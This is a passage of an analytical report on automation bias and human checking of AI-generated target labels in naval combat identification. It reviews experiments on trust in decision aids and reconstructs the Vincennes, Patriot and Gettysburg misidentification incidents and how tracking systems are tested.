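After answering, participants usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the source had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

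| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

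The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often people gave in to wrong advice, because they cover all rounds and about half of the AI's advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the estimates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

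Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Their counts make this doubtful. The cadets' figure is 229 out of 516 rounds, and 516 is close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets should have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right at first and then received correct advice had no reason to switch, but would count as averse. If the cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, such cases would account for about 200 of the 229. The experiment is much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

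Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Responding to a claim of thorough testing is sensible if the claim is true, but the "tested" and "untested" sources in the experiment were equally accurate. An inflated figure from a supplier might well sway the same cadets.

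The comparison doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference, since there was no group of untrained cadets. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI was far more familiar, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. The public's practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

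The design also tested only errors of commission. Nobody had to notice an aircraft the AI had missed, although a missed attack craft could be the worst failure for a frigate.

### Telling people how reliable an aid is

Kahn and colleagues present their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but the basic questions are older. Around 2000, armies were developing a version of IFF for riflemen that put an interrogator on the rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. If the interrogator got no reply, the aid indicated "unknown".

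The 2001 study of misuse and disuse tested people with and without an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, to measure both errors at each level. Later researchers asked whether people would use such an aid better if they knew how reliable it was.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had twenty-four participants decide whether to shoot at figures in a simulation, sometimes with an automated aid and sometimes without. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half of the participants how reliable it was.

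The researchers measured reliance by response bias, which is how readily a person shoots given the same visual evidence. Suppose 80% of the figures that the aid marks "unknown" are enemies, so the odds of an enemy are 4 to 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a participant should hold fire only when what he sees favours a friend by more than 4 to 1. If only 60% are enemies, he should hold fire when it favours a friend by more than 1.5 to 1. Someone whose reliance matches the aid's reliability will therefore shoot more readily when 80% are enemies than when 60% are.

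The participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias more appropriately than those who had to work it out. People who trusted the aid's feedback more also relied on it more, but a higher estimate of its reliability did not by itself go with more reliance.

A briefing before a patrol can't keep up with changing conditions, so researchers next put the aid's reliability on the display. *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) compared four designs, which showed reliability as either a pie chart or a random mesh, either together with the target's identity or apart from it. In a simulated battle, participants relied on the aid more appropriately when identity and reliability appeared together. Those with the mesh also told targets apart better than those with the pie chart. In a second experiment, where participants saw still scenes only briefly, the mesh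 had this advantage only at the lower levels of reliability.

Most frigates' displays would fail this test if they showed a label but left its error rate in a manual. The wording of the error rate also matters. According to Gardony et al., people understand uncertainty better from counts, such as 1 in 10, than from percentages, especially if they are not comfortable with numbers. "Of 100 craft flagged like this one, 27 were armed" is probably harder to misread than "95%" alone.

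These experiments are old, and direct replications with current classifiers are hard to find. Their aids gave simple answers, and the researchers knew how reliable the aids were because they had set the reliability themselves. A navy seldom knows how reliable its classifier is in the waters where it is operating. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026) are still looking for ways to quantify and display reliability during time-critical work, and argue in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* that the usual explanations of AI output are poorly suited to such work.

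*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, an older study, came closer to field conditions. Twelve military police soldiers fired live rounds from rifles fitted with an identification aid, while wearing goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees. The aid was right either always or 60% of the time. Both its reliability and the soldiers' vision significantly affected the results, as the researchers had expected. Twelve people are too few to give precise error rates, but the experiment suggests that the aid's reliability still matters when soldiers are handling real weapons.

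### First impressions in a simulated cockpit

A warship's crew usually works with a system for hours or weeks, and its opinion of the system changes with experience. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tracked this change over short missions in an F-16 simulator. Their 28 participants were 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flying hours, and 14 people with almost no flying experience. Four simulated uncrewed aircraft helped them find enemy air defences.

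Each mission had five tracks, some real targets and some decoys. A tablet in the cockpit showed a confidence score for each track, which combined the readings from all four aircraft. Under the rules of engagement, a score above 80% was a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open the readings from individual aircraft to check whether they supported the combined score. After each decision, participants learned whether the track had been a target or a decoy.

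The scores were correct throughout one mission and wrong throughout another. In a third, the first three were correct and the last two wrong, and in the fourth this order was reversed. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew.

Trust averaged 3.8 in the two missions that began with accurate scores and 2.4 in the two that began with wrong ones. It did not change significantly when the accuracy changed partway through. This is worrying for the frigate, because a scout that labels a few boats correctly on a clear morning could keep the crew's trust after fog has made its labels much worse. But participants saw only two tracks after the change, which gave them little chance to adjust. They also seemed to start afresh with each mission.

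Participants identified tracks more accurately when the scores were good. The trust ratings they gave during missions did not correlate significantly with how well they did. Their trust ratings on a questionnaire after each mission did correlate with accuracy, at 0.41, where 1 is a perfect correlation. People may have trusted the system because the mission went well, so this correlation does not show that trust improved their decisions.

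Scielzo and Lin worked for CAE, the training company that funded the study and developed the interface. Their main aim was to validate a measure of trust. They did not report how often participants opened the individual readings, which would have been more useful to a commander than how much participants trusted the combined score. The pilots reported more trust in technology in general than the novices did, but they were 17 years older on average, so the difference could reflect experience, age or both.

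Long periods of good performance could strengthen the effect of a good start. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. If the scout's labels were right 99% of the time and an officer checked 50 in a watch, the officer would find an error about every second watch. The officer would find nothing wrong in most checks and could easily stop checking carefully.

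### A fuller picture and a busier crew

Checking also competes with everything else a crew has to do. In August 2003, Australian defence researchers simulated a submarine on a covert patrol, watching for hostile vessels among merchant ships and fishing boats. Two frigates and an unmanned aircraft sent it tracks. To see what these shared tracks added to the submarine's own sensors, Huf, Arulampalam and Manning (2006) compared the pictures that three track managers built during the same patrol in *Virtual Battle Experiment AS-4*.

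The network made the picture more complete and helped the submarine track vessels for longer, but it also increased the operators' workload. One likely reason is that a person has to decide whether each incoming track duplicates one the submarine already holds, which is the matching problem described earlier. A commander who asks for more tracks to get more evidence may therefore leave the crew less time to examine each one.

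Huf and colleagues called the study exploratory because their method did not yet allow statistical tests of their hypotheses. They also could not tell whether the fuller picture helped the submarine do its job. The scenario was deliberately slow, so a fast engagement would probably strain the operators more. Modern software does more of the matching, but it passes the difficult cases to the same few people.

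### When a human check adds information

A captain can treat a human check like another sensor. The check adds information only if the checker confirms the label more often for armed craft than for harmless ones. The rates below are hypothetical and apply to craft the scout has already flagged.

| What the checker does | Confirms if the craft is armed | Confirms if it is harmless | Chance that it is armed after confirmation |
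|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the label and agrees | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| Glances at the scout's image, expecting to see a gun | 95% | 80% | 30% |
| Studies the scout's image carefully | 90% | 30% | 52% |
| Studies new video from the helicopter | 90% | 5% | 87% |

A log that recorded only "operator confirmed" would look the same in all four cases. The first two are common ways to satisfy a rule that a human must approve each label, but they are almost worthless as checks.

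The checker needs a source that can reveal the classifier's mistake. A careful look at the scout's own image can show that an object labeled a gun is actually a net hauler. It won't expose a good disguise, but new video from another angle might.

Two sources may also contradict each other. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) reports a NATO official's hypothetical case in which two member states each train an AI model on their own images, with their own labelling conventions, and send a commander contradictory reports. The official asked which report the commander should use, and with what confidence. Both could be right by their own definitions if one country counts a boat with a machine gun as armed and the other counts only boats with missiles. The contradiction is still useful because it prompts a question that a single report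 would not have raised. But the commander cannot weigh the two models without knowing their error rates and what their labels mean.

Checking also takes time. Among 1,000 small craft, the scout's classifier raised 67 flags. At five minutes each, one person could check them all in about five and a half hours. If 20 of the flags come in a single hour, as a fishing fleet leaves harbour, checking them takes 100 minutes, so the officer has to skim or skip some. Forces often buy such software to use fewer people, which makes this worse. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq, which left far fewer people to question Maven's output.

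An officer who finds a mistake has to be free to act on it. Under the rules of Scielzo and Lin's simulator, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack, so some of those who followed a wrong score may have been obeying the rule. Kahn and colleagues argue that when real forces' procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation and not from anyone's automation bias. An officer who has to explain in writing every label they reject, but none they accept, will probably accept more of them. Officers also have to be allowed to answer "I can't tell", and that answer should leave the weapon unfired.

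The last requirement is knowing how the system fails, which a single accuracy figure does not show. Suppose a classifier is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog, and one day in six is foggy. Its overall accuracy is 90%. An officer who knows only that figure will trust it slightly too little on clear days and far too much in fog.

*The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (Fan, Oh and colleagues, 2008) tested sixty command teams, each with a human operator and two software agents, to see whether knowing when the software was likely to fail helped the operators. Many of the software's failures were systematic, so an operator could learn when to expect them. Even minimal knowledge of when to distrust the software improved operators' decisions about using it. This is encouraging, because a rule such as "ignore the label if the horizon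 is not visible" is much easier to teach than the workings of a neural network. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026), a guide from the multinational Joint Air Power Competence Centre, also tells commanders to learn the limits of AI as well as its capabilities. Someone must find those limits for each scout before commanders can learn them.

### What filtering removes

People can check only the data that reaches them, which is very little of what an unmanned system records. Based on the slot sizes given earlier, a whole Link 16 net can carry about 1.2 gigabytes a day. If the scout records 300 gigabytes a day, the net could carry at most 0.4% of it. Fifty tracks, each updated every 12 seconds in a single slot, take about 38 megabytes a day, or roughly one part in 8,000 of what the scout records.

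Critics of filtering worry that commanders will make decisions based on the tiny fraction of data that remains, without knowing what the software left out. Popular Science's *The Navy doesn’t know what to do with all its drone data* points out that commanders have to trust the drone's computer to have processed the data correctly.

Some of the data the software discards could have been useful if combined. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* criticises military networks for sharing finished tracks while discarding unclear echoes that other sensors might have confirmed. Suppose the scout and the helicopter each keep an echo only if it is at least five times as likely to come from a boat as from a wave. Both receive a weak echo from the same spot that is three times as likely to come from a boat, so both discard it. If their errors are independent, the two echoes together are nine times as likely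 to come from a boat, well above the threshold, but the frigate's crew will see no symbol there because neither echo was kept.

One can reply that all command depends on filtering. A lookout sees thousands of waves and reports one boat, and a staff officer reduces a day of reports to a page. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* goes further and presents filtering as an advantage. It opens with a Ukrainian intelligence officer near Bakhmut studying an uncluttered display of enemy markers, each with a threat level and a confidence score. Software has produced the display from terabytes of drone video, far more than anyone could watch.

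The reply is right that sending only a small share of the data is not a problem in itself. Most of the scout's 300 gigabytes are pictures of empty sea, and a captain who received all of them would be worse informed. The comparison with a lookout is less convincing, because the captain can ask a lookout what else was out there but can't review rejected detections that the software has deleted. If the scout keeps its images for a day and sends small crops on request, the captain can recover at least some of what the filter removed.

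Such requests help only with contacts that somebody already doubts. To find the filter's other mistakes, the crew would have to look at craft that the classifier did not flag, of which there were 933 in the example. Sending a random one in twenty of these as 20-kilobyte crops would occupy a Link 16 net for a little over a minute. The sample would help the crew check the equipment, since they would quickly notice a lens covered in salt. It would be a poor way to find a hidden attacker, because it would have only about a 10% chance of including either of the two armed craft that the classifier missed.

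### Trained crews under fire

None of these experiments put a trained crew in danger. The West Point cadets answered a survey that took about 12 minutes, and a wrong answer hurt nobody. Fear and exhaustion could make people rely on a machine more, or make them stick to their first impression and ignore it. The experiments give little reason to prefer one prediction to the other.

Results from students and other civilians may not carry over to crews. *Leading the Convoy* found that military and civilian participants in the same simulation experienced the situation differently and made different decisions. The cadets' results also differed from the public's, but cadets are not experienced officers, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their test with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services.

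The experiments also made errors far more common than a navy would accept in service. About half of the advice in the West Point test was wrong, and so were half of the scores in the F-16 simulator. The pilots and novices in the simulator also learned the correct answer after every decision, so they had reason to be suspicious and could correct themselves. A frigate's crew might see hundreds of correct labels before a dangerously wrong one, and if they turn away from a contact, they may never find out what it was.

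Most of the tests involved one person and one machine, so they could not measure how rank, training and teamwork affect whether an operator speaks up. On a frigate, a junior operator may doubt a label that a senior officer has already repeated aloud, and other ships may be displaying the same symbol.

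## Three engagements in which crews misread their tracks

Trained crews have made fatal identification errors in combat, and investigators have reconstructed some of them in detail. In the cases below, from 1988, 2003 and 2024, crews fired missiles at an airliner and at friendly jets. They used conventional automation, in which software follows rules that engineers have written, rather than unmanned scouts or neural networks. But like the frigate's captain, they had to decide whether a symbol on a display was what it appeared to be.

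### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its combat system, Aegis, tracks aircraft by radar and controls the ship's missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the engagement, largely from the ship's data tapes, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

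The ship's large displays showed the aircraft as a symbol heading for the cruiser. An operator first marked it "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes after take-off, another operator tagged it as an F-14, a type of fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The large displays could not show current altitude, so the crew had to read it from a smaller screen at a console.

The airliner was climbing steadily inside its assigned airway. Its transponder was sending only a Mode III code, which all civilian aircraft use and military aircraft can also send. Aegis recorded all of this correctly, but the ship's report after the engagement differed greatly from that record.

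| | Aegis recording at missile launch | Ship's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100; Mode III, code 6675 |

The F-14 label came from a momentary Mode II reply, a type that only military aircraft send, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The operator responsible for identification had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF control panel accepted replies only from a set distance, which did not change as the track moved, so he was still interrogating the area around the airfield after the airliner had left it. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, and that weather that carried radio signals unusually far could have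 helped it reach the ship. The main Aegis computer, which matched IFF replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

The altitude error is harder to explain. In the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly reported over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment": he had become convinced an attack was under way and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out distances that listeners took for altitudes, or confused the two on his screen. Another operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, when it was falling.

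A reassigned track number may also have contributed to the mistake. Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, but the system then changed the airliner's number to 4131, which the frigate USS Sides had given it. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history of the incident, the cruiser's captain, William Rogers, asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true, but 4474 now belonged to an American jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman.

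Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But an aircraft could still have been given a number that another had used earlier. His own timeline shows that about two minutes before launch, an operator on Vincennes briefly selected track 4474, an aircraft then 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. That is close to the speed in the ship's report and well above the airliner's. But this aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so it matches the report only partly. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his senior officers selected on their own consoles, so they cannot settle the question.

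The crew had other evidence that the aircraft was civilian. It was sending no radar signals typical of an F-14. The ship also had a list of airline flights, although this one had left 27 minutes late. Cox writes that a sailor checked the list and missed the flight, partly because the room was dark and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The airliner did not answer repeated warnings, but the crew sent them on distress frequencies and never on air traffic control frequencies. Some were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would have had no reason to answer them.

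The captain of USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, had already judged the aircraft harmless. He did not tell Vincennes because, according to Cox, he assumed its Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his own. Vincennes did have better data, but its crew misinterpreted it.

Just over seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the missile's impact. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, and the gunboats took up most of his attention during that time. The reports of descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided.

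Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him. He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's own data. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the crew's final, mistaken report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was closing on the ship and had not answered. Crowe also noted that three other crew members had supported the report of descent, though perhaps not independently. If they were repeating what they had heard on the circuit, the crew, rather than the software, had counted the same report more than once.

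### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. In April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Nathan White.

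In the first case, the battery's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards the crew. The object was a Tornado that had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait, following the published procedures for speed and height. In the second case, Patriot classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Both symbols were wrong because the classifications were wrong, so even a crew that read its screen correctly would have seen a missile.

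The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the first error to the rules the Patriot computer used to identify missiles, mainly by their flight path and the lack of an IFF reply. Engineers had made the rules broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

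The Tornado gave no IFF reply. Its encrypted Mode 4 transponder had passed a check on the ground, but the inquiry concluded that it was faulty, most likely because of a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. The battery could not use Mode 1, a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry considered the missing codes a contributory factor, although a power failure could have stopped the Tornado's Mode 1 replies too.

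Other units had information that could have given the crew a fuller picture of the airspace, making them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it fired without human action.

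The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, and they would have seen this on the same screen. But waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile.

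The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns. Its brief public summary gives no decision time for the F/A-18 crew. The board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence units could not reliably exchange or match tracks, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war with 9 ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights.

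With so many friendly aircraft in view of some 60 Patriot units, even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere. Crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, but those two were among only eleven targets in the board's account. The other nine were ballistic missiles. The board wanted operators to have more control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

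In a third incident, a US fighter pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter first.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first hit a jet whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed about 100 feet from another jet. The US Navy released its heavily redacted investigation in December 2025.

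The jets appeared on the cruiser's displays as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis in Yemen. The fear was understandable because the carrier's group had shot down two such missiles and two attack drones around that time, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. But the first jet was a tanker returning from a refuelling mission, and the second had taken fuel from it shortly before.

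Several systems that should have identified the jets were unreliable that night. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 failed for about three hours in the evening. It returned more than two hours before the shots, but it had performed poorly for weeks. The cruiser's IFF had also failed repeatedly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF sometimes showed old replies, left out Mode 5 (the newer encrypted mode) or failed to match replies to the tracks that ships shared through CEC. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An early-warning aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

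The crew on duty had taken over while the jets were returning, and nobody had told them that IFF was not working (The Washington Times, 2025). Investigators described the crew's state of mind as "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Some on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so an unknown aircraft near the carrier would naturally have looked hostile to them.

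Yet investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets to be friendly. A crew that knew the night's plan would have expected them to return to the carrier after their mission. But The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had taken no part in planning the strikes on Yemen and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or return. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit after the first launch, but almost five minutes passed before the group's battle watch captain ordered a halt. Others called for a ceasefire, but the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear them.

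The Navy's summary does not include how long the crew had to decide. Air Force Times places both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT, so if the first launch raised any doubts, the crew had little time to stop the second.

The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning crew members did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged him against everything he could have known, a stricter test than Fogarty applied to Rogers.

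They also counted the faulty IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with this unless "mechanical" excludes software and networks. The IFF fault also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems since the incident.

### Where the errors lay

In each case, the crew could have been wrong about where the object was, what it was, or how well their own equipment was working.

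| Case | Position and movement | Identity | Crew's knowledge of the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Correct in Aegis; crew reported a false descent | Airliner labelled as an F-14 | Operator did not realise that IFF was still interrogating the airfield |
| Patriot, Tornado | Accurate enough for a hit | Aircraft classified as an anti-radiation missile | Neither crew knew that the Tornado's IFF had failed |
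| Patriot, F/A-18 | Accurate enough for a hit | Aircraft classified as a ballistic missile | Not in the public summary |
| Gettysburg | Accurate enough for one hit and one near miss | Jets shown as unknown and taken for cruise missiles | Watch did not know that the ship's IFF was not working |

These tracks could all have had high track quality, and a better radar would not have corrected the labels. The identity errors had different sources. On Vincennes, the crew attached another aircraft's IFF reply to the airliner's track. In the Patriot cases, the software classified the aircraft wrongly. On Gettysburg, the label "unknown" was accurate, and the crew supplied the mistaken identity themselves.

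The captain of the Vincennes would have done better to believe the computer's altitude than his crew's, so the lesson is not simply that crews should trust automation less. The Patriot crews, however, would have done better to doubt the symbol on their screens. The altitude on the Vincennes was measured by radar and reported by the airliner's own transponder, while the Patriot symbol was inferred from a flight path and a missing reply. A commander therefore has good reason to treat a track's speed and heading differently from its label, even when the display shows them side by side.

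Not knowing whether equipment works can be as harmful as a wrong label. Suppose that one in ten unidentified objects approaching a ship is a missile and the rest are friendly aircraft. A working IFF system gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. A missing reply is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, which raises the odds of a missile from 1:9 to 20:9, or about 69%. If the IFF system is broken, the display may look the same, but nothing replies, so a missing reply adds no information and the chance stays at 10%. A crew that wrongly thinks IFF is working will therefore believe a missile is likely when the chance is only 10%.

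### What carries over to AI-generated tracks

A classifier on an unmanned scout would add a source of error that none of these systems had, because it can give a confident label for reasons that no engineer wrote down. The British inquiry could examine Patriot's classification rules and identify those that were too broad, but a neural network has no such list of rules. However, Aegis did not recognise types of aircraft. Software that compared the airliner's climb, code and route with normal traffic might have flagged the F-14 label on Vincennes as doubtful, unless its designers had built in the same assumptions the crew made.

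Several of the older faults could recur whatever method produces the label. A scout could attach a correct label to the wrong boat, as the operator on Vincennes attached an IFF reply to the wrong aircraft. A new watch on the frigate might not know that the scout's camera had failed an hour earlier, and the scout has no crew to tell them. Captains of nearby ships might keep their doubts to themselves because they assume that the frigate has better sensors, as the captain of Sides did with Vincennes. A display could reduce the second risk by showing beside each track which of the scout's sensors are working, so that the new watch does not have to rely on a handover between tired people.

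The comparison has limits. The ships and batteries all had crews who could consult one another and look at several screens, though they still misread their tracks. The frigate's captain cannot question an unmanned scout in the same way but may have more time, because a boat at 40 knots takes 20 minutes to cover a distance that a jet covers in two or three.

The cases also cannot show how often such errors happen. Investigators study disasters, but correct engagements rarely get the same scrutiny, and an operator may fix a wrong label without anyone recording it. The Patriot figures come closest to a rate, because the Defense Science Board counted flights and successful engagements as well as shootdowns, but they leave out the times when Patriot misclassified an aircraft and the crew held fire. According to Fogarty's report, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft or vessels by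 radio in the month before the Vincennes disaster, and only two of the challenges went to airliners. That count does not show how many of the others the crews had first misidentified.

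## How a tracking system is tested and watched in use

Testers can measure how often a tracking system is wrong by running a trial in which they know the identity and position of every object. Accident investigations cannot provide this error rate, because nobody examines most of the engagements that go well.

### Comparing the display with the truth

To check a system's tracks, testers put recorders on the ships or aircraft in an exercise. Each recorder logs its position by satellite navigation, and analysts later compare the log with the tracks that operators saw. CNA, a research organisation that has studied the US Navy's data links since the 1980s, describes how its analyst Paul Symborski does this. He posts up to a dozen observers, one on each weapons system. He usually stands beside the ship's warfare commander, sometimes wearing a headset, to hear how people interpret their tracks.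 Back on shore, his team reconstructs what each display showed, compares it with the aircraft's GPS data, and traces any discrepancy through a full record of the data-link messages. Symborski recalls faults that engineers fixed across the fleet within months, but CNA is describing its own work and gives no success rate.

The observers matter as much as the recordings, because people can misreport what the system shows correctly. On the Vincennes, the computer had the aircraft's correct altitude while a petty officer called out that it was descending. Comparing the computer's data with the aircraft's actual flight path would have found nothing wrong.

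To test the scout, a navy could hire fishing boats and fast craft, fit some with dummy guns, and put a position recorder on each. It would keep the scout's images, tracks and messages, along with a recording of the frigate's display. If a trawler appeared as an attack craft, the images would show whether the classifier had mislabelled it or the tracker had swapped two boats, since the two faults need different repairs. The testers could also use the recorders' data to calculate the measures of picture quality described earlier. They would still know little about any boat that entered the test area without a recorder. Hired crews following a timetable are also easier to track than people trying to hide.

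### What a result covers

In May 2019 the US Navy tested Knifefish, an underwater drone that searches for mines, on 12 missions near the entrance to Boston harbour. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office assesses weapons independently of the people who buy them, reviewed the results in *Knifefish UUV* (2019). The report says the test areas resembled those in which the developers had trained and tuned the classifier, so the office could not assess how Knifefish would perform in different areas. The developers had also already used the few types of dummy mine in the test. The trial produced no data on whether Knifefish could tell a mine from harmless objects that look like one. For a system that tracks ships, the equivalent would be telling an attack craft from a trawler.

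DOT&E sometimes states such a limit in its conclusions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective,’ But Full Extent of Capabilities in Combat* reports that DOT&E found an electronic-warfare system for the F-15 fighter effective "in the environment in which it was tested" but described the system's full capability in modern combat as unknown.

A test result from one class of ship may not apply to another. The Navy tests CEC, the network on which ships share radar measurements, separately on Zumwalt-class destroyers, Ford-class carriers and Aegis ships because their combat systems differ. During the Zumwalt trial in December 2023, equipment failed on another unit due to take part, and the testers could not evaluate how CEC distributed data, one of their main objectives. CEC reached full operational capability in 2005, but DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*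 found too little data to judge the effectiveness of any of these three versions.

A captain can respect such limits only if somebody writes them down. For the scout, the record might look like this.

| Condition | Covered by the trial | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Daylight camera with a clean lens | Night, infrared, salt on the lens |
| Object types | Trawlers, yachts, two kinds of attack craft | Pilot boats, disguised attack craft |
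| Weather | Visibility above 5 km, waves below 1 m | Fog, heavy rain, rough seas |
| Region | One stretch of coast in summer | Other coasts, other fishing seasons |
| Jamming | None | Any interference with radio or satellite navigation |
| Software | One version, on the scout's own processor | Later versions, other hardware |

Six conditions with three settings each make 729 combinations, far too many to test one by one. Fewer than 20 well-chosen combinations can include every pair of settings, such as fog with jamming. These tests can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as fog, jamming and an unfamiliar type of boat.

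### How many encounters a trial needs

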